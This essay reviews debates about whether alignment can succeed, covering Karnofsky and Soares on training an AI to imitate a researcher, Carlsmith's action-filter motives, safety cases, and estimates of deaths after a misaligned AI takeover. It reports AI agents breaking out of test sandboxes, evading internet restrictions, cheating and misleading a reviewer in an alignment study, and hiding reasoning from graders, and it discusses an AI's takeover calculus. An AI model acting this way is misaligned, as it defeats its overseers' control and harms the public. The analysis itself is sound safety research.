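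This plan needs systems that are good enough to help and that people can trust. Barak reports that, in the book's view, an AI is either too weak to do more than help a little with interpretability or already too clever to trust. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* accepts that progress may be gradual and predictable until AIs can do research on their own, but expects a jump to superintelligence soon afterwards unless somebody interrupts it. In that case, the hard part would be stopping at the useful stage. How long that stage lasts also matters a lot. A commenter on *The problem*, a statement of MIRI's views, thought that three years of work with AIs near human level would make a takeover look about three times less likely.

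Yudkowsky has a separate objection to using AIs as inspectors. In point 35 of MIRI's text, one AI designs nanotechnology and another checks it, and both secretly want things that people do not. The designer commits to sharing the universe with any inspector that approves the design. This works only if the inspector can verify the commitment, which Yudkowsky says a human-level intelligence could not do. His example therefore applies to superhuman inspectors but not to Christiano's weaker ones. Against those, Yudkowsky can use point 30, where he claims that nobody weaker than the designer could work out everything the design would do.

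### Safety cases

Besides counting passed tests, engineers in dangerous industries write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For an AI, the argument might be that it lacks the ability to do serious harm, that its surroundings would contain it, or that it would not try to do harm. A good safety case would come close to the "justifiable cause to believe" that Yudkowsky asks for. It would also have to state the context, so that readers could judge whether the tests resembled the setting where people planned to use the AI.

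OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains one of the most advanced models by rewarding it. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and thought they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Yudkowsky says much the same in point 12, though he thinks developers should stop for that reason.

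According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds that would block further progress, and keep a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders. A grader that punished suspicious reasoning could teach the model to leave it out. Yudkowsky makes this argument in point 27: training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. So OpenAI has adopted at least one precaution that the pessimists' analysis supports. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and a critical try could also come later, when the company or its customers use the model.

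OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. The company added that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, and that it depends heavily on restricting what models can reach. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These exercises are useful, but if a model did not try its hardest, the barriers would look stronger than they were.

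A safety case based mainly on containment might be enough for the strawberry task, since the AI could do the work in a closed room. It could not justify a pivotal act that an AI had to carry out in the outside world, because people would have to let the AI out, and the case would then depend on the AI's aims.

### Warnings so far

One reader asked Barak in 2025 for the least worrying event he would expect to lead to a pause in development. An example came within a year. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened its controls after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal testing. In November, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and monitoring all internal use of frontier models with tools. Gradual progress has therefore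 given at least one leading developer warnings it could survive, and the developer changed its practices in response.

The warnings were most useful for improving containment. The Hugging Face attack in July showed that OpenAI could not rely on sandboxes alone, and the company now uses several kinds of barrier and monitoring. The attack is weaker evidence about the pessimists' main fear. The agents seem to have been mostly interested in a scorer, so they were not the patient schemers in Yudkowsky's argument. They were also not quite what Daniel had asked for, since nobody reported them plotting to take control of the company that made them. The attack counts against the idea that AIs will hide every dangerous tendency until they can win, but only for AIs at that level of ability.

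A critic of Barak complained in 2025 that developers already saw growing failures and responded with one-off patches. The agent that got around OpenAI's internet restrictions in September 2026 gave this complaint some support. Cutting whole training clusters off from the internet is a much bigger change than a patch, but it restricts what the agents can do without changing what they would do if they could. It will also make later evidence harder to interpret. If agents with no internet access don't break into anyone's computers, the company will know that the barriers held but will learn little about the agents.

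## Asking only that it avoid obviously terrible actions

Christiano and others hope that weaker AIs will do much of the research needed to align stronger ones. The weaker AIs would have to be safe themselves, and Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has suggested requiring only that they reliably avoid obviously terrible actions, such as designing and releasing a bioweapon. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) summarises a written exchange about whether an AI could meet this requirement and still do useful research. Soares, who reviewed the summary and broadly endorsed its account of his views, thinks an AI very probably could not do both with current methods.

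Karnofsky uses "reliably" to mean in the situations the AI will actually face, which may differ from its training but don't include everything imaginable. The AI doesn't have to accept shutdown in circumstances so strange that nobody can say what shutdown means, or want what humanity would want on reflection. It may also do things nobody asked for, so an AI that made twenty spare strawberries would fail Yudkowsky's task but meet Karnofsky's bar. Karnofsky's bar is stricter in one way than the survival bar, which allows up to a billion deaths.

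Karnofsky admits he can't state a rule for identifying terrible actions. Developing a chemical that is both poisonous and useful could be terrible or acceptable, depending on the circumstances. He expects to know a terrible action when he sees it, but the AI would have to recognise it without him, possibly in a situation he has never thought about.

### Imitating Alice

The two men agree that one obvious way of training an AI to do research would probably end badly. If developers reward an AI mainly for results and keep pushing it to do creative things that people can't do, they also push it to gain resources, keep its options open and avoid shutdown. They can penalise terrible actions only when they notice them, so the AI learns to avoid actions they would catch. This training offers no protection once the developers can no longer catch or stop the AI.

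To find out where they disagreed, Karnofsky proposed a hypothetical training process that he thought was well towards the safe end. It starts with a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, trained to predict text. He and Soares assumed that this training would give the model the raw ability to stand in for the best alignment researchers. Developers would then use about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to train it to act exactly like a particular researcher, called Alice. Since Alice doesn't do terrible things, both men thought a completely faithful imitation of her would be safe.

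Karnofsky used the process to decide how much hope to have, though he did not mean it to be realistic. If it had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, he would think humanity might get lucky with more practical methods. If the chance was 10% or less, he would think people needed something much better, such as big advances in understanding what happens inside AI systems.

Soares expects the imitation to go wrong in the following way:

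1. Early in training, the model learns shallow facts about Alice. Her favourite colour is blue, and when she finishes studying one neuron in a network, she starts on another.
2. These facts stop being enough. Alice finishes the last neuron and has to work out how they all fit together, and nothing she has done before shows the model what comes next.
3. To predict her now, the model needs general habits of pursuing a goal, such as gathering knowledge that might be useful later and removing obstacles. Without them it just ambles. It might have Alice decode the first neuron again or write pages that lead nowhere, which is harmless but useless.
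4. One of these habits is reflection. A researcher who needs a new direction asks what she is really trying to achieve, and the answer can change her aims as well as her methods. An AI that does this many times may end up with aims that nobody chose.
5. The model learns Alice's aversion to terrible actions much less well. She wouldn't murder strangers for their money, but neither would a sensible person who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, because murder would be a bad way to go about it. The model can predict what Alice does without telling these motives apart.
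6. When research takes the AI far beyond its training, it notices mistakes in how it pursues goals, because they cost it knowledge or options. Mistakes in its aversion don't cost it anything, and some of them remove an obstacle.

Soares means that the AI develops new concepts and starts to think in new ways, as people often do in research, not that it rewrites its own code. He adds that developers couldn't prevent these changes in its thinking without also stopping the research.

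Step 5 looks open to objection if the training data includes Alice's private thoughts, which would show no secret love of paperclips. Soares answers that the model could treat her as a bit inconsistent, do some slightly poor philosophy and conclude that she is selfish underneath. He calls the example blatant and implausible, and offers it only to show the kind of error he means.

### What each would have to see

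Karnofsky accepts that a useful AI researcher must have new insights, and that nobody would have a clear way to fix a dangerous AI if the process produced one. But he thinks a realistic amount of training might be enough to instil an aversion to obviously terrible actions, since avoiding them is such a low bar. He also thinks an AI could do alignment research of any quality while being "dumb in many ways" and not especially reflective. He suspects that his disagreement with Soares about how research works matters more. If he shared Soares's view, he would expect the AI to end up in much stranger situations, and would find it much less plausible that the aversion would survive them.

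Karnofsky believed that Soares was about 85% confident in his view. Soares traced this confidence to a game he had played against himself. A pessimist describes how the AI goes wrong after training, an optimist names something in the training data that would have corrected the fault, and the pessimist looks for a subtler fault or a shallower lesson the AI could have learned instead. The optimist wins if the faults become so far-fetched that the AI could finish its work before any of them mattered. Soares conceded that the moves are made up and that players would struggle to agree on whose were less plausible. One reader wanted to see Karnofsky and Soares play a few rounds, and another suggested that a group play for a while and write up the results. Without any rounds to examine, outsiders have little reason to adopt a figure as high as 85%, although the game explains why Soares finds the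 general reply "we just don't know" unconvincing.

They tried to name evidence that could change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should reconsider if all of these things happened:

- Developers trained an AI by roughly the methods of early 2023.
- The AI still seemed silly in important ways, or showed few signs of reflecting on its goals.
- It was the main contributor to alignment research about as impressive as the weaker papers on a list that Karnofsky gave, which included work by Anthropic and Redwood Research. The research had to wrestle with the problem and could not depend on a trick.
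- Everybody was still alive.

Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AIs were often lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable in alignment. Soares was less hopeful that this test would give a clear signal, because he thinks much of the alignment research that others admire is hopeless. Karnofsky recognized that they might both feel vindicated by the same AI-written paper. He could not suggest a similar test for the aversion to terrible actions, because Soares expects that aversion to fail only in situations that are exotic in some way.

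### How much research needs reflection

A commenter on *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* gave an example of the habit that worries Soares. The commenter is almost certainly the alignment researcher John Wentworth, because the comment describes several weeks of work on a problem about abstraction that he is known for. He had been trying to prove that a certain probability distribution must have a particular form, but became convinced that it didn't. So he asked why he had wanted the result and how he could achieve that purpose another way. Researchers do this within minutes when a small idea fails and over years when a whole approach does.

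An AI might apply the same habit to its main assignment. If its operators ask it to work out corrigibility and it discovers that the original formulation is impossible, it might ask what it wanted from corrigibility and look for another way to get that. If its goals only roughly match its operators' wishes, it is most likely to find loopholes where the two differ. Wentworth gives the argument much less weight than Soares does. He thinks researchers need to let go of failed ideas, but that for competent researchers the slow part is finding useful, correct pieces of a theory among a vast number of possibilities. He still thought Karnofsky's training process was "pretty doomed", partly because it could fail in other ways.

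A later review, apparently by Vanessa Kosoy since it relies on her idea of "metacognitive agents", disputes a point on which Karnofsky and Soares agreed. She doubts that even an accurate imitation of a person is safe, because plenty of people would abuse unlimited power. She is not much reassured that alignment researchers have never built nanomachines to take over the world. She can imagine situations in which she would think it right to build them, so a good enough imitation of her would sometimes build them too, and the outcome would depend on whether it judged the situation correctly.

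Kosoy sides more with Soares on research itself. She argues that even purely mental work requires planning how to think and reflecting on one's methods, and her own work on alignment made her reflect on her values. She fears that any imitation good enough to be useful might also be too good to be safe. But she calls this disagreement mostly a battle of intuitions and thinks neither side has a decisive case. She also wonders why Karnofsky expected a small amount of reinforcement learning to be enough, given its importance in later models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. If developers need a lot of it, real training will look more like the case that both men considered dangerous.

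Karnofsky had discussed a related worry with other readers, one of whom proposed a human mind running a hundred times faster. Karnofsky thought he and Soares would both call it safe. The reader was less sure, because a mind with that much time to reflect could reach strange conclusions. Karnofsky compared this to the worry that humanity's values will change over many generations. He thinks that worry has some merit, but that a misaligned AI would drift much further than people would, and in worse directions. His answer is reasonable for a society whose members can restrain each other, but less so for one fast mind.

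Another commenter suggested applying this low bar by having an AI regularly summarise its plans and ask a language model whether most people, or most experts, would consider them obviously unintended or dangerous. Nobody would have to list the terrible actions, because the model would have learned about them from its training text. But the commenter meant this only for an AI that sincerely wants to avoid such actions, and Soares doubts that training would produce one.

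### Motives that only have to be good enough

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith defends a similar standard against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He takes them to argue that present methods will give AIs strange motives, that such an AI would most prefer a world people consider worthless, and that a superintelligence could get what it prefers. He accepts much of this for an AI that pursues some long-term outcome as hard as possible, because even a small error in its goal could ruin the result. But he doesn't think anyone should build such an AI. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks their motives can safely contain more errors.

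His reason is that these motives concern actions instead of outcomes. An AI that wants to minimise the number of lies in the world might tell one now to prevent five later. An AI that won't lie checks whether the action it is considering is a lie and, if so, doesn't take it. Carlsmith compares this to a filter. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest possible action.

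Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produced the same behaviour throughout training. The concepts will disagree about some cases, but the second AI won't necessarily tell a dangerous lie, just as two honest people can disagree about odd hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy in practice. Carlsmith thinks the book mostly shows that strange motives will produce strange behaviour somewhere, whereas it needs to show that they will produce catastrophic power-seeking in the situations AIs will really meet. He knows of arguments that slightly wrong values are disastrous when an AI maximises them, but not of comparable arguments about slightly wrong versions of corrigibility.

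An AI's capabilities also affect how good its motives have to be. If an AI would gain 1 from a successful takeover and lose 10 from a failed one, it would need better than a 10 in 11 chance of success before an attempt looked worthwhile. Developers who kept its chances below that would not have to remove all of its ambition. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares usually imagine an AI for which takeover is so easy that it gives up nothing by trying, so any ambition at all would lead it to try. He is mainly interested in less powerful AIs that could help with alignment research.

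He concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as earning money over ten years, and that these AIs' scruples will often conflict with their goals. An AI that won't lie may find a way to take over without lying. If the scruple has too little weight, the AI will override it when the stakes are high, and if it has too much, the AI will be too cautious to be much use. An AI might also come to understand the world in new terms to which its old concept of lying no longer clearly applies. This last problem closely resembles Soares's worry about reflection, and a filter does not solve it.

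Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this objection in their book's online supplement. They write that today's AIs may only occasionally face situations radically unlike their training, but that a superintelligence would face them constantly because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith considers this plausible but not inevitable, because developers could make an AI more capable while it has no chance to seize power, then train and test it at its new level before trusting it with anything important. They could also keep training it on samples of its real work, so that the work never differed much from the training.

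In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book puts little weight on slightly wrong values, such as caring about love and happiness but forgetting music, because present technology won't come that close. He expects an AI whose goals look partly right in training but are best satisfied by outcomes far from what its makers hoped for. That is a larger error, but it still concerns what happens when an AI maximises something, which Carlsmith's filter is meant to avoid.

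One reader's objection to the essay applies more directly to the filter. The reader argued that humans want to follow norms largely because they care about what kind of person they are, whereas AI training rewards results, so a rule against lying might remain superficial in a system that works mainly to get those results. Another comment repeated the pessimists' point that good behaviour from AIs too weak to escape control is poor evidence about stronger ones. Carlsmith had complained that pessimists count bad behaviour as evidence and ignore good behaviour, and he is right that they should learn from both, even if less from the good.

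### AI agents that fix other AIs

By 2026, researchers could test AIs on some alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery of users, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests.

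Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code, and the agents then had about half an hour on one GPU to train the target model. They shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. The rules banned them from using test data or copying good behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the target's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

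The main score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed. A model that went from 0.4 before training to 0.7 afterwards had closed half the gap to 1. The agents had to improve three to five tests at once, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which makes it hard to do well by fixing one test and neglecting the others. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 53%, but its geometric mean would be 0.

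The agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For every fault, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced nearly all the faults in longer simulated conversations.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high on average. The size of the lead also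 depends on whether the agents' best method is compared with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20% on average, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The study is good evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply, but weak evidence that they have better ideas than people.

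In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This trial is closer to the plan of using weaker AIs to align stronger ones, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score came from the kind of automated audit that Sonnet was trying to improve.

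Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the cheating was obviously terrible or led to a reported result. But misleading a reviewer is a small example of what Karnofsky and Soares both feared, that an AI would learn to avoid only what its overseers can see. The monitor caught these cases partly by reading the agents' reasoning, and the researchers warn that an AI more intent on reward might hide its reasoning.

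### Whether this is the dangerous kind of research

Soares's warning concerned research that goes on after the plan has run out, and these agents mostly had a plan:

| | The AI in Soares's argument | Chen and colleagues' agents |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | The AI has to work out what to do next and why | People chose the ten faults and the tests |
| New ideas | It needs concepts that nobody has had before | They mostly improved published methods; 98% of the attempts on flattery used one known technique |
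| Signs of progress | Often unclear | A score after every attempt |
| Time to reflect | A long project, in which its aims can change | A fresh session for each attempt, with notes from earlier ones |

The study falls short of what Soares said would be dangerous, so its good results don't refute him. His position already allowed that a shallow imitator could analyse a thousand neurons in the way that people had analysed ten, and this work is closer to that than to Alice's moment of decision. It probably doesn't meet Karnofsky's standard for changing Soares's mind either, because people designed the study and decided what would count as success. It does give some support to Karnofsky's view that AIs can do useful alignment work without much reflection. How much this helps depends on how much of the remaining work people can divide into tasks with a score. Chen and colleagues say their results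 may not extend to research that is open-ended and hard to supervise, and they did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

An earlier Anthropic study came a little closer. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the study as work on how people could supervise AIs smarter than themselves. Its AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic says they did better than human researchers. The problem is open, so the agents could not look up the answer. But people had still defined the problem and could compare the results, whereas Soares worries most about an AI that has to decide for itself what the problem is.

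Present AIs may also fall short of Karnofsky's bar in ordinary use. After Claude models broke into real organisations during security tests, Anthropic said that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The company found that one kind of faulty reasoning was less common in its newer models, and it suspects that changes in training are responsible. It has also added a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no solution within the permitted scope. The exercise resembles Wentworth's dead end on a small scale, since the AI has to report failure or find another way to reach its goal.

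## Asking only that some people survive

Suppose training, off-switches and tests all fail, and an AI that doesn't share human values takes control of the world. Yudkowsky has said he would count any survivors as a success, and *AGI Ruin* treats extinction as the near-certain result of getting alignment wrong. Some critics agree that a takeover would be a disaster but expect many people, perhaps most, to survive.

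### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), considers an AI that is truly indifferent to people and all other life on Earth. He gives several reasons why it would kill them anyway:

- **Fuel.** Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. With extra energy early on, an AI could expand sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range. It could mine the asteroids as well, so their existence is no reason to leave the Earth alone.
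- **Side effects.** If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, the Earth would freeze.
- **Rivals.** People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Soares thinks it would be easier to take people apart than to watch them for ever.

Soares answers the objection that people haven't killed all the cows by saying that nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into anything more useful than a cow, and that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived. The remaining horses survive because some people like having them around. An AI that liked having people around would let them survive too, but making it feel that way is an alignment problem.

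Christiano, replying to Soares, mainly disputes the size of these incentives. He thinks burning the biosphere would speed things up negligibly, and that a fairly advanced civilisation could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to security and face less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from people. Another participant thought such a civilisation could easily provide several superintelligent guards for every human being. A third suggested that the AI could just destroy people's technology, since eight billion people without it would not build a rival any time soon. But he added that most of them depend on global supply chains to stay alive, so this easier precaution could kill billions without causing extinction.

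Christiano takes the side effects more seriously, though he worries less about the Dyson sphere than about pollution and heat from very rapid industrial growth on Earth. The AI would have to slow this growth a little to keep the planet habitable.

### A little sunlight

The Earth intercepts a tiny share of the Sun's light. Seen from the Sun, it is a disc with a radius r of about 6.4 million metres. By the time the light reaches the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with a radius d of about 150 billion metres. The Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

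πr² ÷ 4πd² = r² ÷ 4d² ≈ 4.5 parts in ten billion

Some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky replies with an analogy to the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. 4.5 parts in ten billion of that is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that doesn't give him a reason to. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things that cost $77 each, he could buy fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

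Yudkowsky also doubts that people could pay for their sunlight. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, it needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries' workers keep existing whatever happens. A horse's work may be worth less than its hay, and a superintelligence could probably produce more with the Earth's sunlight than people could.

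This refutes the argument from the size of the Solar System. It also means the size hardly matters if the AI does care. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food would take much more, though still a small amount. As Yudkowsky says of Arnault, nearly everything depends on whether he wants to spend the money.

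His argument also depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight it could get. As evidence that AIs can be persistent, he describes a security test of OpenAI's o1-preview. The computer that the model was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found another way in, started a new copy of that computer and had it print the answer. This shows that a model can be very persistent about an assigned problem, but not that it wants more of everything. Yudkowsky adds that if one company's AI was content with a single solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another AI. This point is more persuasive, because his argument needs only one AI to be ambitious.

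### How little concern might be enough

If an AI has even a faint wish to keep people alive, it matters how little it would have to give up to do so. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI by about a month and reduce its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If distant galaxies moved out of reach at a steady rate over ten billion years, a one-month delay would put about one in 120 billion of them out of reach.

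A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He estimates that people would give more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. Humans are the only minds of this kind anyone has observed, so he finds it odd to be confident that AIs will care a million times less. He puts the odds that AIs will care enough at close to even.

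Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favours, for example, and were not clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly. Christiano replies that if so many accidents can make a species kinder, other minds will probably have a few of their own. Developers also reward AIs for appearing considerate and train them to imitate people. He accepts, though, that evolution shaped people while they were still rather stupid, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become cleverer. If kindness were a handicap in that training, it could eventually disappear.

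An AI that cares a little about people may also not care enough to spare them, even if doing so would take only a tiny share of its resources. A reader of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. It would then value eight billion people as much as eight million stars, far more than the Solar System. But if 10<sup>21</sup> stars are within reach, the AI would lose about eight billion of them to the one-month delay, a thousand times more than it would give up to save everyone. Leaving people the sunlight would still be a small loss, only a fraction of one star's light.

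Christiano's argument works much better if the AI sets aside a share of everything it has for people, as someone might give 1% of their income to charity, than if it places a fixed value on each life and compares the total with the value of a whole universe. Nobody knows which a trained AI would do.

### Concern that takes the wrong form

Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human niceness depends on many details, so a very different mind that filled them in differently would probably end up with something people wouldn't recognise as nice.

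*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops this argument. It distinguishes two similar-sounding situations. In one, an AI has all of humanity's values but gives them a low weight, and people get a small but pleasant part of the universe. In the other, it has a few values that resemble human ones, and the resemblance may not help people. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the second far more likely.

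They also expect an AI's preferences to affect each other. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children and larvae that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might edit people in the same way. Even a wish for free people to get what they want could go wrong:

- The AI grants every wish within a small budget, and somebody soon wishes for humanity to be destroyed.
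- It keeps people apart so that they can't kill each other, and all but the most careful ruin their own lives with foolish wishes.
- It holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts all living things nearly equally and builds a paradise for nematode worms.
- It copies human minds into a computer and leaves them there, and the first to master the system becomes a permanent dictator.

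Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. Several of them, including the one where an AI enforces the values of the 2020s, would meet a criterion that requires only that some people survive. They therefore better support the claim that the future won't be good than the claim that no one will survive.

Christiano thinks the examples make kindness seem harder than it is. When people try to help a creature and it plainly hates the help, they usually try something else. In his view, an AI would not need a complete theory of human wishes to notice that people don't want to die. Soares answered that the danger was subtler, since people might agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He asked whether an AI that wants to satisfy a baby's preferences should let the baby grow up.

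Soares said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep people and change them to suit itself instead of killing them. He thought the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in a thousand, and wasn't sure where his estimate would end up. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another part of the book's supplement, says that its authors mostly expect a superintelligence to kill people, "but only mostly". The AI might instead store people's brains as a record of what the Earth used to be like, which the authors don't consider a good outcome.

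### Someone else might pay

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if someone else made it worthwhile. It might expect to meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or for records they could use to recreate humans. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them. Even if few aliens were interested, one buyer could be enough.

Christiano makes a stranger proposal that doesn't require the two sides to meet. A civilisation that wanted to protect itself could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward those that treated their makers kindly. A real AI that had just taken over could not be sure it wasn't one of the simulated AIs, so it would have some reason to be kind.

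Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI thinks it has a one in a million chance of being in such a simulation, and that the reward for kindness is a hundredth of a universe. The expected reward would then be one part in 100 million of a universe. If kindness used one part in a billion, the AI would gain, on average, ten times what it gave up. But it would have to reason this way, believe that the simulators exist and guess correctly what they want.

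Some critics replied that the plan still depends partly on solving alignment, which it is supposed to replace. Humans in other possible histories could bargain for mercy only if they had solved alignment and still controlled something worth trading. Greenblatt's reader thought such histories would be too rare to offer much, and gave this route about a 1% chance of making an AI care. He gave trade with aliens only 5% to 10%, because the aliens would have to want these particular humans alive and not accept a trillion other happy beings instead. Another commenter objected that someone who relies on helpful aliens has already given up on the problem.

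Soares has said that one version of this idea seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. But he also said he hadn't thought much about whether people would end up on a spare asteroid, in an alien zoo or nowhere at all, and he did not claim to be highly confident that they would have no future. These possibilities are too uncertain to plan around, but they make it harder to defend the claim that extinction is nearly certain.

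### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt tries to combine these considerations in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized practically all power, and he excludes takeovers achieved through deals with people that the AIs then mostly honour. He counts someone as dead if the AI changes them into a very different person without their informed consent, but not if they willingly become a digital copy. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years.

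On these assumptions, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. With a population of eight billion, the average would be four billion deaths. He considers three causes:

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider damage |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth that makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
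| AIs that want people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, failed attempts before it, and killing to keep power afterwards | 5%, if industry does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average |

His figure for industry starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cares or because someone would pay it. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, so the chance that people are spared is 0.85 × 0.8, or nearly 70%. A stronger motive, which he thinks is about 30% likely, would improve the odds a little, as would the possibility that the AI doesn't want rapid growth, and these bring his estimate to about 75%.

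An AI with a slight motive to keep people alive might still fail to do so for several reasons. It might be impatient and consider a month's delay a large loss. It might be in an industrial race with other AIs, where slowing down to protect people would mean losing a large share of the resources. Or it might never get round to protecting them. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of carrying out extremely small priorities unrelated to their other work, however few resources these require. This is a good objection to the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so would take few resources, since the main obstacle could be the attention needed to act on such a small wish at all.

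Needing few resources to survive also does little to protect people during the takeover. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity may kill billions of people because it can't otherwise be sure of winning. Christiano likewise thinks people are more likely to die in a war than because an indifferent AI takes the resources they need. If two AIs are fighting, a few days' advantage could decide which of them gets nearly everything, though a few days would hardly matter to a single AI in full control. A weak AI might also threaten people and carry out the threats.

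Greenblatt adds the chances of extinction from the three causes to get about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another quarter of the population to the expected deaths. Most of the inputs are guesses, and the totals depend heavily on his 85% estimate that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. The reader who assigned probabilities to each route put that chance at only 10 to 15%, which would make extinction far more likely. Another commenter put average deaths after a takeover at around 89%, partly because a misaligned AI might behave much less predictably than one that carefully invests in acquiring galaxies.

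Greenblatt has also changed his estimates. In an earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that an AI which had taken over would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two in three chance that it would kill everyone. He later lowered the first figure to about 20%. Nobody has data to test these estimates, so they are most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

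### From certain death to 5%

MIRI's text of *AGI Ruin* gives no argument for Yudkowsky's claim that getting from near-certain extinction to a risk below 5% would take only slightly more effort, but Soares's view of slight concern suggests one. If an AI will spare people only when its makers have learned to aim it accurately, then makers whose AI leaves any survivors have already solved most of the problem. The book's supplement makes a similar point, that engineers skilled enough to build an AI with every human value except a love of novelty could almost certainly stop it from going ahead before they had finished.

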